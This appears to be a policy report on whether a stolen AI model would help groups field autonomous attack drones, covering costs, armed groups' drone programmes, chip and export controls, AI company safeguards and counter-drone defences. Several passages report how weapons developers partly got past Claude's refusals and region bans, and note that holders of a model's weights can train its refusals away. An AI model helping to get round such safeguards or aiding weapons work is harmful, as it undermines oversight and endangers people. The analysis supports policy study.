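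A stolen frontier model would help a group less, because groups can already get that kind of help. Anthropic found that a weapons cell in northern Yemen had used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. Within hours of a rocket test that apparently failed, the cell asked Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation software that worked without Claude. More capable AI might have helped the cell find the fault, but nothing in the case suggests that a lack of access to models held it back.

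How much a stolen model would add for a state-backed group depends on the sponsor. A sponsor with good models of its own can supply one, so the group does not need a stolen copy. A stolen model is useful if the sponsor lacks combat footage, or if it wants to hide its involvement by handing over software made by another country.

The value of a stolen model varies more among states than within other groups. Russia and Ukraine have years of their own recordings, so each would probably learn more from finding out what fools the other's model than from using it in its own drones. A state with a drone industry but no recent war could put a stolen vision model into thousands of drones and use it to label its own pictures, and it has the engineers to keep the model up to date.

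## What fielding such drones costs, and who could do it

The fifth premise, that the user can afford to field a copied model, is harder to satisfy than it looks from the price of a finished drone. A Ukrainian attack drone with AI guidance sells for less than many hobby camera drones, but that is the price of one more drone from a company that has already paid its engineers, tested its software and found its suppliers. A newcomer has to do all of this before the first drone is of any use, even with a stolen recognition model.

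### The first drone and the ten-thousandth

A simple formula separates the two kinds of cost:

cost per drone = unit cost + fixed cost ÷ number built

The unit cost covers the parts and assembly of one more machine. The fixed cost covers engineers, test flights, training and setting up a supply of parts, and stays roughly the same regardless of fleet size. But training and supply costs grow somewhat with the fleet, so the formula slightly underestimates the cost of large fleets.

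Suppose the unit cost is $1,500 and the fixed cost is $500,000. Both numbers are assumptions, not estimates for a real project.

| Drones built | Fixed cost per drone | Total cost per drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | $51,500 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $6,500 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | $50 | $1,550 |

With these numbers, a builder spends more on fixed costs than on hardware until the fleet passes 333 drones. An unpaid hobbyist would spend less money but still have to put in the hours.

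A stolen model saves only what its holder would otherwise have spent on making one. The next table divides up the assumed $500,000.

| Part of the fixed cost | Assumed amount | What a stolen model saves |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling images, training the model | $100,000 | Most of it |
| Engineers who fit the software to the drone | $200,000 | Nothing, unless the copy includes autonomy software that suits the new drone |
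| Test flights and lost drones | $100,000 | Little or nothing |
| Training crews | $50,000 | Nothing |
| Setting up a supply of parts | $50,000 | Nothing |

The first amount is roughly what a large labelling job would cost. Labelling one picture from each hour of Enabled Intelligence's war footage would take 8,300 hours, which would cost $83,000 at an assumed $10 an hour. That would leave $17,000 for training and nothing to buy the footage, which the owner refuses to sell.

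If the theft saves the full $100,000, the cost per drone falls from $51,500 to $41,500, or 19%, for a builder making ten drones, and from $1,550 to $1,540 for one making ten thousand. A stolen model therefore saves a small builder much more per drone, but that builder must still pay four-fifths of a fixed cost that was already hard to afford.

The real saving is smaller because theft also costs money, and because the alternative to stealing a model is usually adapting a published one. If adapting a published model costs $30,000, stealing one saves at most $30,000. AI coding tools, which are available to anyone with an account, could easily save more. If they halved the $200,000 cost of engineers, they would save $100,000, as much as a stolen model does in the best case.

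### What AI-guided drones sell for

The essay *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* prices the TFL-1, a terminal-guidance module for FPV drones from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, at $150 to $620. Taken literally, that range is for the module without the drone, but other reports give prices well below it. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* gives $50 to $100, and DroneXL (2026) reports a price of around $70 in October 2025.

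The prices of the firm's own drones support the lower figures. According to dev.ua's *"Lupinis" drones from startup The Fourth Law are now available*, the basic version costs 18,000 hryvnias and the version with the module costs 21,000, a difference of about $70. The upper part of the essay's range is closer to the price of a whole drone. The essay may also have mixed up several products, since Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's arms industry, lists another of the firm's modules, which helps pilots spot incoming attack drones, at around $300.

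Complete drones cover a much wider range:

| Drone | Date of the price | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyriy FPV drone with the TFL-1 | September 2025 | $448 | DroneXL |
| The Fourth Law's FPV drone with the TFL-1 | Around the end of 2025 | $480 | Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
| The same firm's night version | December 2025 | A little over $1,000 | dev.ua |
| Small American attack drones, first order | 2026 | $5,000 | U.S. Army |
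| Hornet | May 2026 | $5,000 to $12,000 | Euromaidan Press |

The American LUCAS, a larger long-range attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, costs $35,000, as DroneXL (2026) reported in March.

A person still picks every target for the three cheapest drones. The Hornet does more by itself, but it is also a much bigger aircraft, so the difference in price is a poor measure of the cost of autonomy. The computer that investigators found in the Molniya costs only a few hundred dollars, which suggests that hardware for onboard target selection adds hundreds of dollars to the cost of a drone, not thousands.

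The low Ukrainian prices depend on volume. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* says the TFL-1 took nearly two years of engineering, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that a large team spent almost a year making the system ready for mass production. If ten engineers each earned $40,000 a year, two years of work would cost $800,000. DroneXL reports that Ukrainian factories fit the firm's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. At 20,000 a month, the engineering cost spread over one month's output is $40 a drone. An armed group that repeated the work for 100 drones would spend $8,000 per drone on engineering alone, almost 17 times the price of the finished Ukrainian product.

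Most groups would therefore find finished modules more useful than a file of weights, because the modules include the engineering. The Fourth Law supplies government customers and drone makers, and Velhan reports that its module works only with Ukrainian systems, even if Russia captures one. If that restriction works, it protects against diversion as well as capture, but nobody has published an independent test of it.

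The firm's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says the module adds about 10% to the price of a drone (the company has also said 10–20%) and makes strikes two to four times as likely to succeed. DroneXL calculates from these claims that each successful strike becomes roughly 40–70% cheaper. Velhan reports that all of the first ten test launches hit their targets, but that a pilot in a combat brigade said about half of the brigade's first 20 strikes succeeded. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a hit rate of around 80%. A group with less practice than a Ukrainian brigade would probably do worse than any of these figures.

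### What the American purchases show about supply

The United States is trying to reach similar prices by buying in bulk. In June 2026 the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* described a two-year, $1.1 billion programme that had ordered 30,000 small attack drones and would order 60,000 more in September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, confirmed the plan to buy about 60,000 from the winners of the programme's second contest.

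The expected savings have shrunk. The original plan was to bring the price down to $2,300 a drone, and an official told the Senate that the goal was under $2,000. By June the War Department was aiming for about $3,000.

Deliveries are also late. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026) reports that the programme's public tracker listed 22,320 drones on order in late August and only 13,440 delivered. Officials cite 30,000 on order. Three of the 11 winning companies had finished their orders. The article attributes the delays to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with American law, which bars the military from using Chinese components. Russia and Ukraine use Chinese components to build millions of drones a year.

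An armed group does not follow American procurement law, so this shortage would affect it differently. A group that needs 50 drones also needs far fewer parts than the Pentagon. The group's supply problem is to keep buying parts without customs officers, banks or sellers noticing.

### How drones spread among armed groups

Drones have become cheaper and easier to use, which has made them more attractive to armed groups. These groups can now gain three abilities that once belonged mainly to states: scale, speed and range. Scale means fielding many drones or using them often. Speed means both fast flight and fast decisions. Range includes how far a drone can fly and how far away its operator can be. All three can increase the harm a group does and its chance of surprising a stronger opponent.

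In this scheme, AI guidance mostly makes drones easier to use, because the pilot no longer has to steer through the last seconds of an attack. It also extends the range of control, because the drone can finish its flight after losing its link to the pilot. Neither effect helps a group that cannot get drones.

The scheme explains the spread of drones better than its timing. Prices fall steadily, but groups have adopted drones in bursts. Hezbollah and Hamas experimented with drones for years with help from Iran. Islamic State then turned consumer drones into weapons on a large scale between 2014 and 2018, and most other groups copied its methods in the following years. Drone use in Ukraine could set off another burst, and several groups have already begun to use FPV drones.

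Islamic State is the best historical evidence of what a group can do without a state sponsor. At its peak it carried out 60 to 100 drone attacks a month, and it also used drones for reconnaissance and to film propaganda. The group held Mosul, a city with factories and a university, and recruited people with technical training. Its buyers used at least 16 companies in seven countries. According to the US Treasury, one front company took part in more than $500,000 of drone-related transactions in the first half of 2016.

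That sum happens to match the fixed cost in the example, so a large armed group can raise that much. But Islamic State spent it on drones flown by remote control, and it held territory where it could train and experiment. Few groups since have had both the money and the territory.

### Where the drones and skills came from

| Group | Drones | Skills | State support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houthis, Yemen | Iranian designs and parts, with commercial parts from other countries | Iranian training and technical help | Very large |
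| Hezbollah, Lebanon | Iranian-made drones at first | Iranian help, and long experience of Israeli drones | Very large |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, Syria | Modified commercial drones and its own workshops | Islamic State's methods, captured drones, reported Ukrainian advisers | Some, late in the war |
| Jihadist groups in the Sahel and around Lake Chad | Mostly commercial drones | Methods that Islamic State spread in its propaganda | None clearly documented |
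| Mexican cartels | Mostly commercial drones | Apparently hired or self-taught operators | None clearly documented |

State support largely explains how far a group's drones can fly. According to an American intelligence assessment from 2024, the Houthis' Iranian-supplied drones have ranges of 900 to 2,500 kilometres, and the group has struck targets in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. The groups in the Sahel have no comparable sponsor and use drones for filming, reconnaissance and short-range attacks. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, write that Hamas started its drone programme early but developed it more slowly than Hezbollah until it, too, received Iranian support.

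A sponsor's support matters less to whether a group uses drones at all. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, has used armed drones in Mali, and Nigeria's government has acknowledged drone attacks on its bases by an Islamic State affiliate. US border officials told Congress in December 2024 that they had recorded more than 6,900 drone flights near the Mexican border in a recent six-week period. They did not attribute every flight to a cartel, but the number suggests that criminal groups can operate drones routinely without a sponsor.

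Hayat Tahrir al-Sham is the hardest case to classify. It governed territory, made components with 3D printers and set up a dedicated drone unit, which Paterson and Khalil say played an important role in overthrowing Syria's government in December 2024. The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had also sent the group about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators. If so, the group built its own programme and then got help from a state, including people who already knew how to use the newest type of drone. The operators may have mattered more than the drones, which would have cost well under $100,000 at Ukrainian prices.

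### Whether any of these groups has used AI to choose targets

Gamba (2025), in *Above the Battlefield*, writes that Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State now use AI-assisted drones for surveillance and targeted strikes. "AI-assisted" could mean that the drones choose targets, which would be important, or it could refer to features that many consumer drones have, such as following a moving object or avoiding a wall. The article names no drone, date or attack to show that these groups' drones choose targets, and the only AI-equipped drone it describes in any detail is Russian.

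The better-documented attacks can be explained without AI. Islamic State's pilots flew its quadcopters by hand. Shahed drones, which Iran has supplied to the Houthis, normally fly to coordinates that the crew enters before launch. They need no pilot in flight, but they would hit the same spot even if the target had moved.

The two teams that Anthropic caught using Claude are not examples either, since the Yemeni weapons cell was working on rockets and missiles and the Russian freelancers were not an armed group. If an armed group does let a drone choose whom to attack, that may be hard to prove, because somebody would have to recover the drone's computer and read its data.

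### Skills as a limit

Paterson and Khalil conclude that violent plots involving drones have increased sharply over the past five years, that domestic defences do not match the threat, and that accessible technology is making drones easier to modify. They recommend national counter-drone task forces, internationally coordinated safety rules for manufacturers, and specific policies on 3D printing. Their evidence is a list of cases rather than a yearly count, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The Australian Federal Police, which has an interest in the subject, funded the project, but most of the cases rest on public arrests.

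British police arrested a doctoral student in 2023 for using a 3D printer to build a drone for Islamic State. American authorities stopped two drone plots in 2024. Belgium foiled another in October 2025, and in November Australian police arrested seven people who had explosives and a drone. The brief mentions no onboard AI in any of these plots. The suspects seem to have been trying to build fairly simple weapons, though these cases are a biased sample because more skilled plotters might be harder to catch. Turning a drone into a weapon is still difficult for individuals, and investigators may notice them when they try.

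The brief's main findings include AI-assisted navigation among the accessible technologies that lower barriers. It later says that developing AI-enabled navigation takes advanced coding, testing infrastructure and specialist knowledge, whereas almost anyone can learn 3D printing. Both statements are reasonable if the first is about buying a product with AI in it and the second is about developing one. A copied model falls between these cases, because someone else has developed it but the holder still has to make it work.

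AI has made coding much easier, as the Russian freelancers' work with Claude showed. It can also explain specialist subjects, but without proper flight records it cannot tell a beginner what went wrong on a flight. Of the three requirements, it helps least with test sites.

Flying skill matters less than it used to. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the programme gave only two hours of training in the first American contest. But those drones came from professional manufacturers, with working software and people to ask for help. A group that builds its own system needs someone who can find out why the software lost its target, a skill that takes much longer to learn than flying.

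Testing need not cost much money. It takes 59 flights to be reasonably confident of a low false-alarm rate, and even if every flight destroyed a $480 drone, the total would be about $28,000. Testing also requires a place with realistic objects to recognise, where the drones can fly repeatedly without anyone reporting them. Finding such a place is easy for an army and possible for a group that holds territory, but very difficult for an individual in a city.

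### The four kinds of user

| User | Money | Skill | Access to test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Low | Varies widely, but depends on one person | Poor |
| Armed group | Low to very high | Often good at flying, usually weak in AI | Good only where it holds territory |
| State-backed group | Medium to high | Good if the sponsor sends people | Usually good |
| State | High | High | Good |

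States can pay the fixed cost and spread it over so many drones that it adds little to the cost of each. They are limited by the supply of parts, as the American programme was, and by how fast their armies can absorb new equipment. A stolen model might save a state time, but the money saved would be trivial next to a $1.1 billion programme.

An individual can afford a drone and download a recognition model for free. Making the two work together reliably is much harder, and an individual would be doing that work for only a few machines. A stolen model would not provide a test site or a second engineer. Someone with unusual skills could manage the integration, especially with AI tools, but every plot in the Lowy brief was simpler.

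Armed groups vary the most. A cartel may have more money than a small state's drone programme and could hire engineers, but it has less reason to do so while its pilots can fly ordinary drones, because its opponents do much less jamming than the armies in Ukraine. That could change if governments protected more places with jammers. A poor group in the Sahel has plenty of empty land for testing, but few specialists and little money for failed attempts.

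State-backed groups can avoid the fixed cost if a sponsor has already developed and tested an AI-guided drone. The sponsor supplies the finished drone and perhaps an instructor, and pays little more than the unit cost for each extra drone. The group can then pass the equipment to others whom the sponsor did not intend to arm. In June 2024 American intelligence officials assessed that the Houthis were discussing weapons supplies with al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda affiliate in Somalia that could hardly have developed such drones alone.

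## Controls on chips, AI services and drone sales

A stolen or leaked model can't be recovered once strangers have copied it. Whoever holds a copy still needs a computer to run it, a drone to carry that computer and often some help with programming. Governments and companies can control all of these to some extent, and they can punish whoever passed the model on. Such controls work best on products with few legitimate buyers, so they work less well on most parts of a cheap drone, which have millions.

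### American chips in Russian drones

Ukraine's military intelligence publishes a database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons. CSIS picked out the drone parts in the January 2026 version that could be used for AI.

| Type of part | Number | Share from US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |
| All | 705 | About 56% |

Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. The shares are based on where a company has its headquarters, so an American firm's chip counts as American even if a factory in Asia made it.

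CSIS counted every processor that could in theory support AI, so the 705 in the table are not all AI computers. It also says that open sources cannot fully show what these parts contribute to Russian autonomy. Nvidia's Jetson boards are better evidence because their main purpose is to run AI models. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) found nine Nvidia entries among the database's 6,377 in November. Each entry describes a part, not a weapon, so the nine entries could represent a handful of boards or thousands. They cover seven types of weapon, including the Lancet and the V2U, and the Molniya is an eighth.

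Nvidia says the board was never sold in Russia, according to DroneXL. It could still have reached Russia through resale, since Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that the board is available that way. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* summarises an investigation of customs data by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which found that more than 300 companies had supplied Nvidia products to Russia since the full-scale invasion, including firms in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. Most of the goods were on American and EU sanctions lists.

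Most of these companies made only one such delivery, which is a serious problem for enforcement because blacklisting a supplier after a delivery may not prevent another. Deliveries averaged about €330,000 per company, enough to buy 1,100 Jetson modules at an assumed €300 each. However, the total covers all Nvidia products, and the share spent on Jetsons is unknown.

Investigators trace a part from its serial number. The manufacturer can look up which distributor received it, and the distributor can look up the first buyer. After that, investigators have to rely on resellers' paperwork. The module in the V2U was mounted on a board from the Chinese company Leetop, so the first buyer may have been a firm that builds small computers for anyone who orders them. Ukraine published details of two Russian and two Chinese companies involved in supplying and assembling that drone's components, but Jackson,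 a lawyer, calls such a designation a lead rather than proof.

Tracing sometimes leads to prosecution. The head of one Finnish intermediary in the Yle investigation faces charges of violating sanctions. But investigators usually get the serial number from a wrecked drone, too late to stop its flight.

Sanctions can still make chips scarcer and more expensive. If smuggling doubled the price of a $300 module, a state building 10,000 drones would pay an extra $3 million, while a group building 20 would pay $6,000 more. The group might avoid the increase entirely, because sanctions on Russia don't stop someone in another country from buying a module that schools and factories use.

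### Tracking and locking chips

American lawmakers want a way to check where exported chips are. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, would let the government choose among inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and location signals. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add a version of the act to the annual defence bill.

A location signal can work by timing. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the exchange takes limits how far away the chip can be:

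distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the chip answers within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow answer shows little about where the chip is, because the network could have caused the delay. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it cannot find a missing one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group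 that supports the act, gives a better reason to think tracking is feasible, citing working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip.

According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, negotiators were still discussing the act as part of the defence bill in mid-November. The version a House committee passed in March would give the government a year to require tracking, up from 180 days in the original. Rehman also objects that it calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move chips back before inspectors arrive.

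None of this would apply to the computer in a Molniya. Huizenga's text rules out requiring the mechanisms for chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also found that the draft bill excluded consumer hardware and edge devices, which run AI on the spot, as a drone's computer does. The original bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), defines the chips it covers mainly by export classes for advanced processors. In *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, Nvidia staff put one older Jetson in a different class, 5A992.c. The act would be more relevant to somebody with a stolen frontier model, who needs data-centre chips to run it.

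Lawmakers could extend the act to small modules, but a drone does not need to go online, so there would be no signals to time. A licensing lock would be more effective. In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster wanted to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed, and he now plans a bill that would require licences to operate advanced processors. A Jetson with such a lock might need a new licence every month, and a smuggled one would stop working when its licence ran out.

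A licensing requirement would make farm robots and survey drones, which also work offline, depend on a licensing server. Whoever controlled or hacked that server could disable machines around the world. Huizenga's amendment says that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch. Many buyers would presumably switch to another company's unlocked chips, and a small recognition model doesn't need an Nvidia chip.

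### Export law for models and software

Arms-export law covers software as well as hardware. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require a licence to export listed military goods and their technical data, including directly related software. Emailing a controlled file abroad counts as an export, and so does showing it to a foreign citizen in the United States. Forty-two states, including Russia and most of Europe, use a common control list under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement. The list includes software specially designed or modified for military equipment.

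One drone can therefore contain parts under very different rules. Nvidia's Orin modules are not under ITAR, according to *AGX Xavier and Orin Export Information*, another thread on Nvidia's forum. ITAR very probably covers a recognition model that a contractor trained to guide a missile. It does not cover a published model that recognises trucks in traffic, even though that model could guide the same missile after some retraining.

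These laws deter contractors, who could face prison for selling a model abroad, much more than they deter a foreign hacker or an army that picks up a wreck.

The law also acts too slowly to stop a file from spreading. In 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published plans for a 3D-printed pistol. Within days the State Department invoked the arms-export rules and had the group take the plans down. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and they are still easy to find.

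In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Open-weight models were exempt. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

The rule would not have covered drone models anyway. Training a small vision model on 100 million pictures, at 50 billion operations per picture, takes 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, a twenty-millionth of the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover those in doorbells and car-park cameras. A government would have to define the controlled models by what they recognise or by who trained them, as arms-export law already does.

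On 16 October 2026, China proposed broader export controls covering 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers installing a restricted model abroad, but not using one through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases.

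That exemption is sensible, because requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. It also means the controls would not affect the versions of Qwen and DeepSeek that Russian developers already build on. The controls could matter for future models if Chinese developers published less, but the draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

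### What AI companies can refuse

Someone with a stolen vision model may still want a commercial AI service to write the software around it. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban customers from using their models to develop weapons. They enforce these bans by training the models to refuse, checking who their customers are and watching for suspicious use.

Customer checks offer limited protection. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, yet the Russian freelancers who programmed attack drones had nine accounts. A company can ask for an identity document to check who is opening an account, as OpenAI has done for some business customers, but it still won't know what that person will do with the account.

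Monitoring software typically scans customers' conversations for signs of banned use, and investigators look into the accounts it flags. So few customers are building weapons that false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are building weapons. If the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the others, investigators get 900 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. Drone work is especially hard to sort because code that steers toward a marked vehicle looks much the same whether the drone is meant to film it or hit it.

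Still, Anthropic caught both the freelancers and the Yemeni weapons cell. These measures slow a weapons developer down and give the company evidence it can pass to the authorities.

A company can also refuse a government, though the government may then go elsewhere. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Klare, 2026, *AI Goes to War*). Anthropic later refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to an account on longform.social, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February 2026 by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. The Intercept (2026) sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, so outsiders still can't fully check which limits the companies agreed to.

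A company can refuse requests or close accounts only while the model runs on servers it controls, so it can't enforce its policies on a copy that runs offline. A copied model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing, and a small vision model has no trained refusals.

Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use, with a later exception for the United States and some allies, but Russian developers adapted the model for their army anyway.

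### Registration, identification and sales

American and European drone rules are mainly meant to keep ordinary flights safe. They let police link a drone to its owner only if the owner cooperates.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Drones of 250 grams or more, and any drone flown for work | Operators of drones of 250 grams or more, and of most lighter ones with a camera |
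| Identification signal | Required for drones that must be registered; enforced since March 2024 | Required since January 2024 for most drones with an EU class mark and for riskier flights |
| Drones built at home | The pilot adds a transmitter or flies at an approved site | Low-risk flights need no signal, but heavier drones must stay away from people |
| Check on the buyer's purpose | None | None |

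The signal, called Remote ID, works like a number plate that anyone nearby can read by radio. In the American version, the drone broadcasts an identification number, its position and height, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. If someone flies carelessly over an airport, police can use this information to find the pilot.

An attacker who assembles a drone from parts has no reason to register it or fit a transmitter. The European rules don't require a signal from many homemade drones, and only hobbyists would follow a rule that did. Knowing the pilot's position is also less useful when a drone navigates itself, because the person who launched it may be gone by the time it arrives. Remote ID does make it easier to rule out harmless drones. At an event where every permitted drone broadcasts, guards can concentrate on the ones that don't, if radar or cameras can detect them.

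Drone sales rules mostly target the country of origin instead of the buyer. Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 that the US Federal Communications Commission had blocked sales of new Chinese models but still allowed older ones from manufacturers such as DJI. This may reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it doesn't stop a dangerous buyer from buying an older model or a different brand.

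Some exporters also evade controls on complete drones. Finnish Customs suspects that almost 3,500 drones declared for another country, worth more than €2 million, ended up in Russia. They cost roughly €600 each, about the same as ordinary camera drones. In February 2026 a Finnish court sentenced two Russian students for unlawfully exporting drones and laser rangefinders, among other goods, to Russia, according to Global Sanctions (2026). Complete drones are still easier for customs officers to identify than parts such as motors, which have many other uses.

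### The talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could restrict the weapons themselves, whatever chips and software they contain. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of government experts has met since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference at the end of 2026.

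Most governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on these weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The United States and Russia were among the five states that voted against it. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, and the Canadian think tank CIGI concluded in 2026 that limits had become less likely.

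A treaty would be more useful against the companies that supply armed groups than against the groups themselves, which would not sign it, or states at war, which might ignore it. Russell's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* gives the example of the Kargu, a drone whose Turkish manufacturer claimed it could recognise faces and strike autonomously. According to the UN, non-state actors received Kargus, and fighters used the drone in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. It is disputed whether any of those drones attacked without an operator. But a group that can get such a drone from a manufacturer or a sponsor does not need to copy an AI model.

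### Russell's argument for controlling hardware

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks governments should concentrate on hardware because they cannot contain code. Commercial drones already have software that lets them avoid obstacles and follow a particular person. Russell argues that once somebody adapts this software for killing, it will spread around the world, and that the only plausible countermeasure is to limit the machines that can run it.

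Russell does not expect this to stop small attacks, because there seems to be no obvious way to prevent someone from building a few autonomous weapons. A few would not be very different from a few remotely piloted ones, although assassinations could become harder to prevent without a radio link to jam or trace. Russell is concerned about mass use. Each remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so a small group can fly only a few at once. Autonomous drones remove that limit, and anyone who could assemble enough of them would have a weapon of mass destruction.

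Russell therefore wants states to stop people from converting civilian products into weapons in large numbers. Manufacturers would check their customers, program drones to stay out of certain areas and build in hardware switches that can disable the drones. Intelligence agencies would look for people who stockpile components or set up assembly lines. Makers of remotely piloted weapons would design them so that a software change could not make them autonomous. The precedents are the limits on how much uranium a person may own and the inspections that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons.

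Russell's claim about code is well supported for published models, such as the one the V2U reportedly runs, but less convincing for guarded models, which can spread only if someone steals or leaks them.

Drone parts are harder to control than uranium, which hardly anyone has a reason to own. The motors, batteries, cameras and small computers in a drone are also used in toys, tools, farm equipment and delivery robots. A rule strict enough to stop a determined buyer would burden all of those industries. Built-in limits also depend on manufacturers, who may not want them. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, replaced its American no-fly limits with warnings that pilots can dismiss. People who assemble their own drones can leave such features out.

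The chemical precedent partly answers this objection. Phosgene is a poison gas that is also used to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its industrial use but requires countries to declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year. A similar rule for drones could require sellers to report an unexplained order for 40,000 motors while exempting a hobbyist's order for four. This fits Russell's concern with mass attacks, and an armed group would find it harder than a state to hide purchases on that scale.

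Orders for small motors, however, would be harder to monitor than chemical plants, which are large and stay in one place. Many factories make these motors, and a toy company might order 40,000 of them in an ordinary month. A buyer can also split an order, possibly among hundreds of companies, as the 300 that supplied Nvidia products to Russia suggest. Reporting would work only if the countries that make the parts, above all China, participated.

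## Stopping autonomous drones in flight

If prevention fails and someone launches a drone, defenders can still try to stop it before it reaches its target. This takes two stages: detection (finding the drone and working out whether it is a threat) and defeat (making it crash, land or miss). Albon (2024), in *For Replicator 2, Army wants AI-enabled counter-drone tech*, quotes Doug Bush, then the US Army's acquisition chief, who included a decision between the two stages and said a defender can act only "if you're allowed". An onboard AI model weakens defences that rely on radio but has little effect on the others.

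### What a silent drone changes

An ordinary drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands. A radio detector picks up these signals and can often locate both the drone and the pilot. A jammer disrupts the signals with radio noise. If a drone flies on its onboard model and transmits nothing, there is no signal to detect or link to jam. The Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antennas.

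| Method | What it relies on | Effect of an onboard model |
|---|---|---|
| Radio detector | Signals from the drone or its pilot | Finds nothing if the drone is silent |
| Radar | Reflections of its own pulses | None |
| Microphones | Engine or propeller noise | None |
| Cameras | Visible light or heat | None |
| Jamming the control link | A link to cut | Useless if the drone needs no link |
| Jamming satellite navigation | A drone that steers by satellite | Much weaker if the drone can steer by camera |
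| Nets, guns, interceptor drones | Physical contact | None |

Losing the radio detector matters because the other sensors have weaknesses too. Small drones can be hard to tell from birds on radar, and buildings block the radar's view. Microphones have a short range in a noisy city. In *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (Air Force Times, 2026), the commander of one Ukrainian interceptor unit said the unit needed better radar most.

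Some autonomous drones still transmit radio signals. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) reports that Russia has begun linking its attack drones through small modems that pass signals from one drone to the next. Operators need a link like this to watch the flight or change the target, and radio detectors can pick up its signals.

### How far jamming still works

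Jamming satellite navigation can send a drone off course even if it has no pilot. Jamming was already becoming less effective against Russia's long-range drones before they began to steer by camera. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) cites antennas that resist jamming as one reason Russian strikes had become more effective.

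In October 2026, Ukrainian officials described a camera-based system called Susanin on the Geran-4 and Geran-5, Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Like the Molniya, these drones can navigate by matching the camera view with stored pictures of the ground. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, says jamming does not affect a drone flying this way.

Ukrainian military intelligence says the upgraded Geran-4 uses the Susanin camera system alongside satellite navigation and motion sensors. Its designers presumably kept the satellite receiver because it still helps, so although jamming doesn't affect the camera, it may make the drone less accurate when the camera's view is poor.

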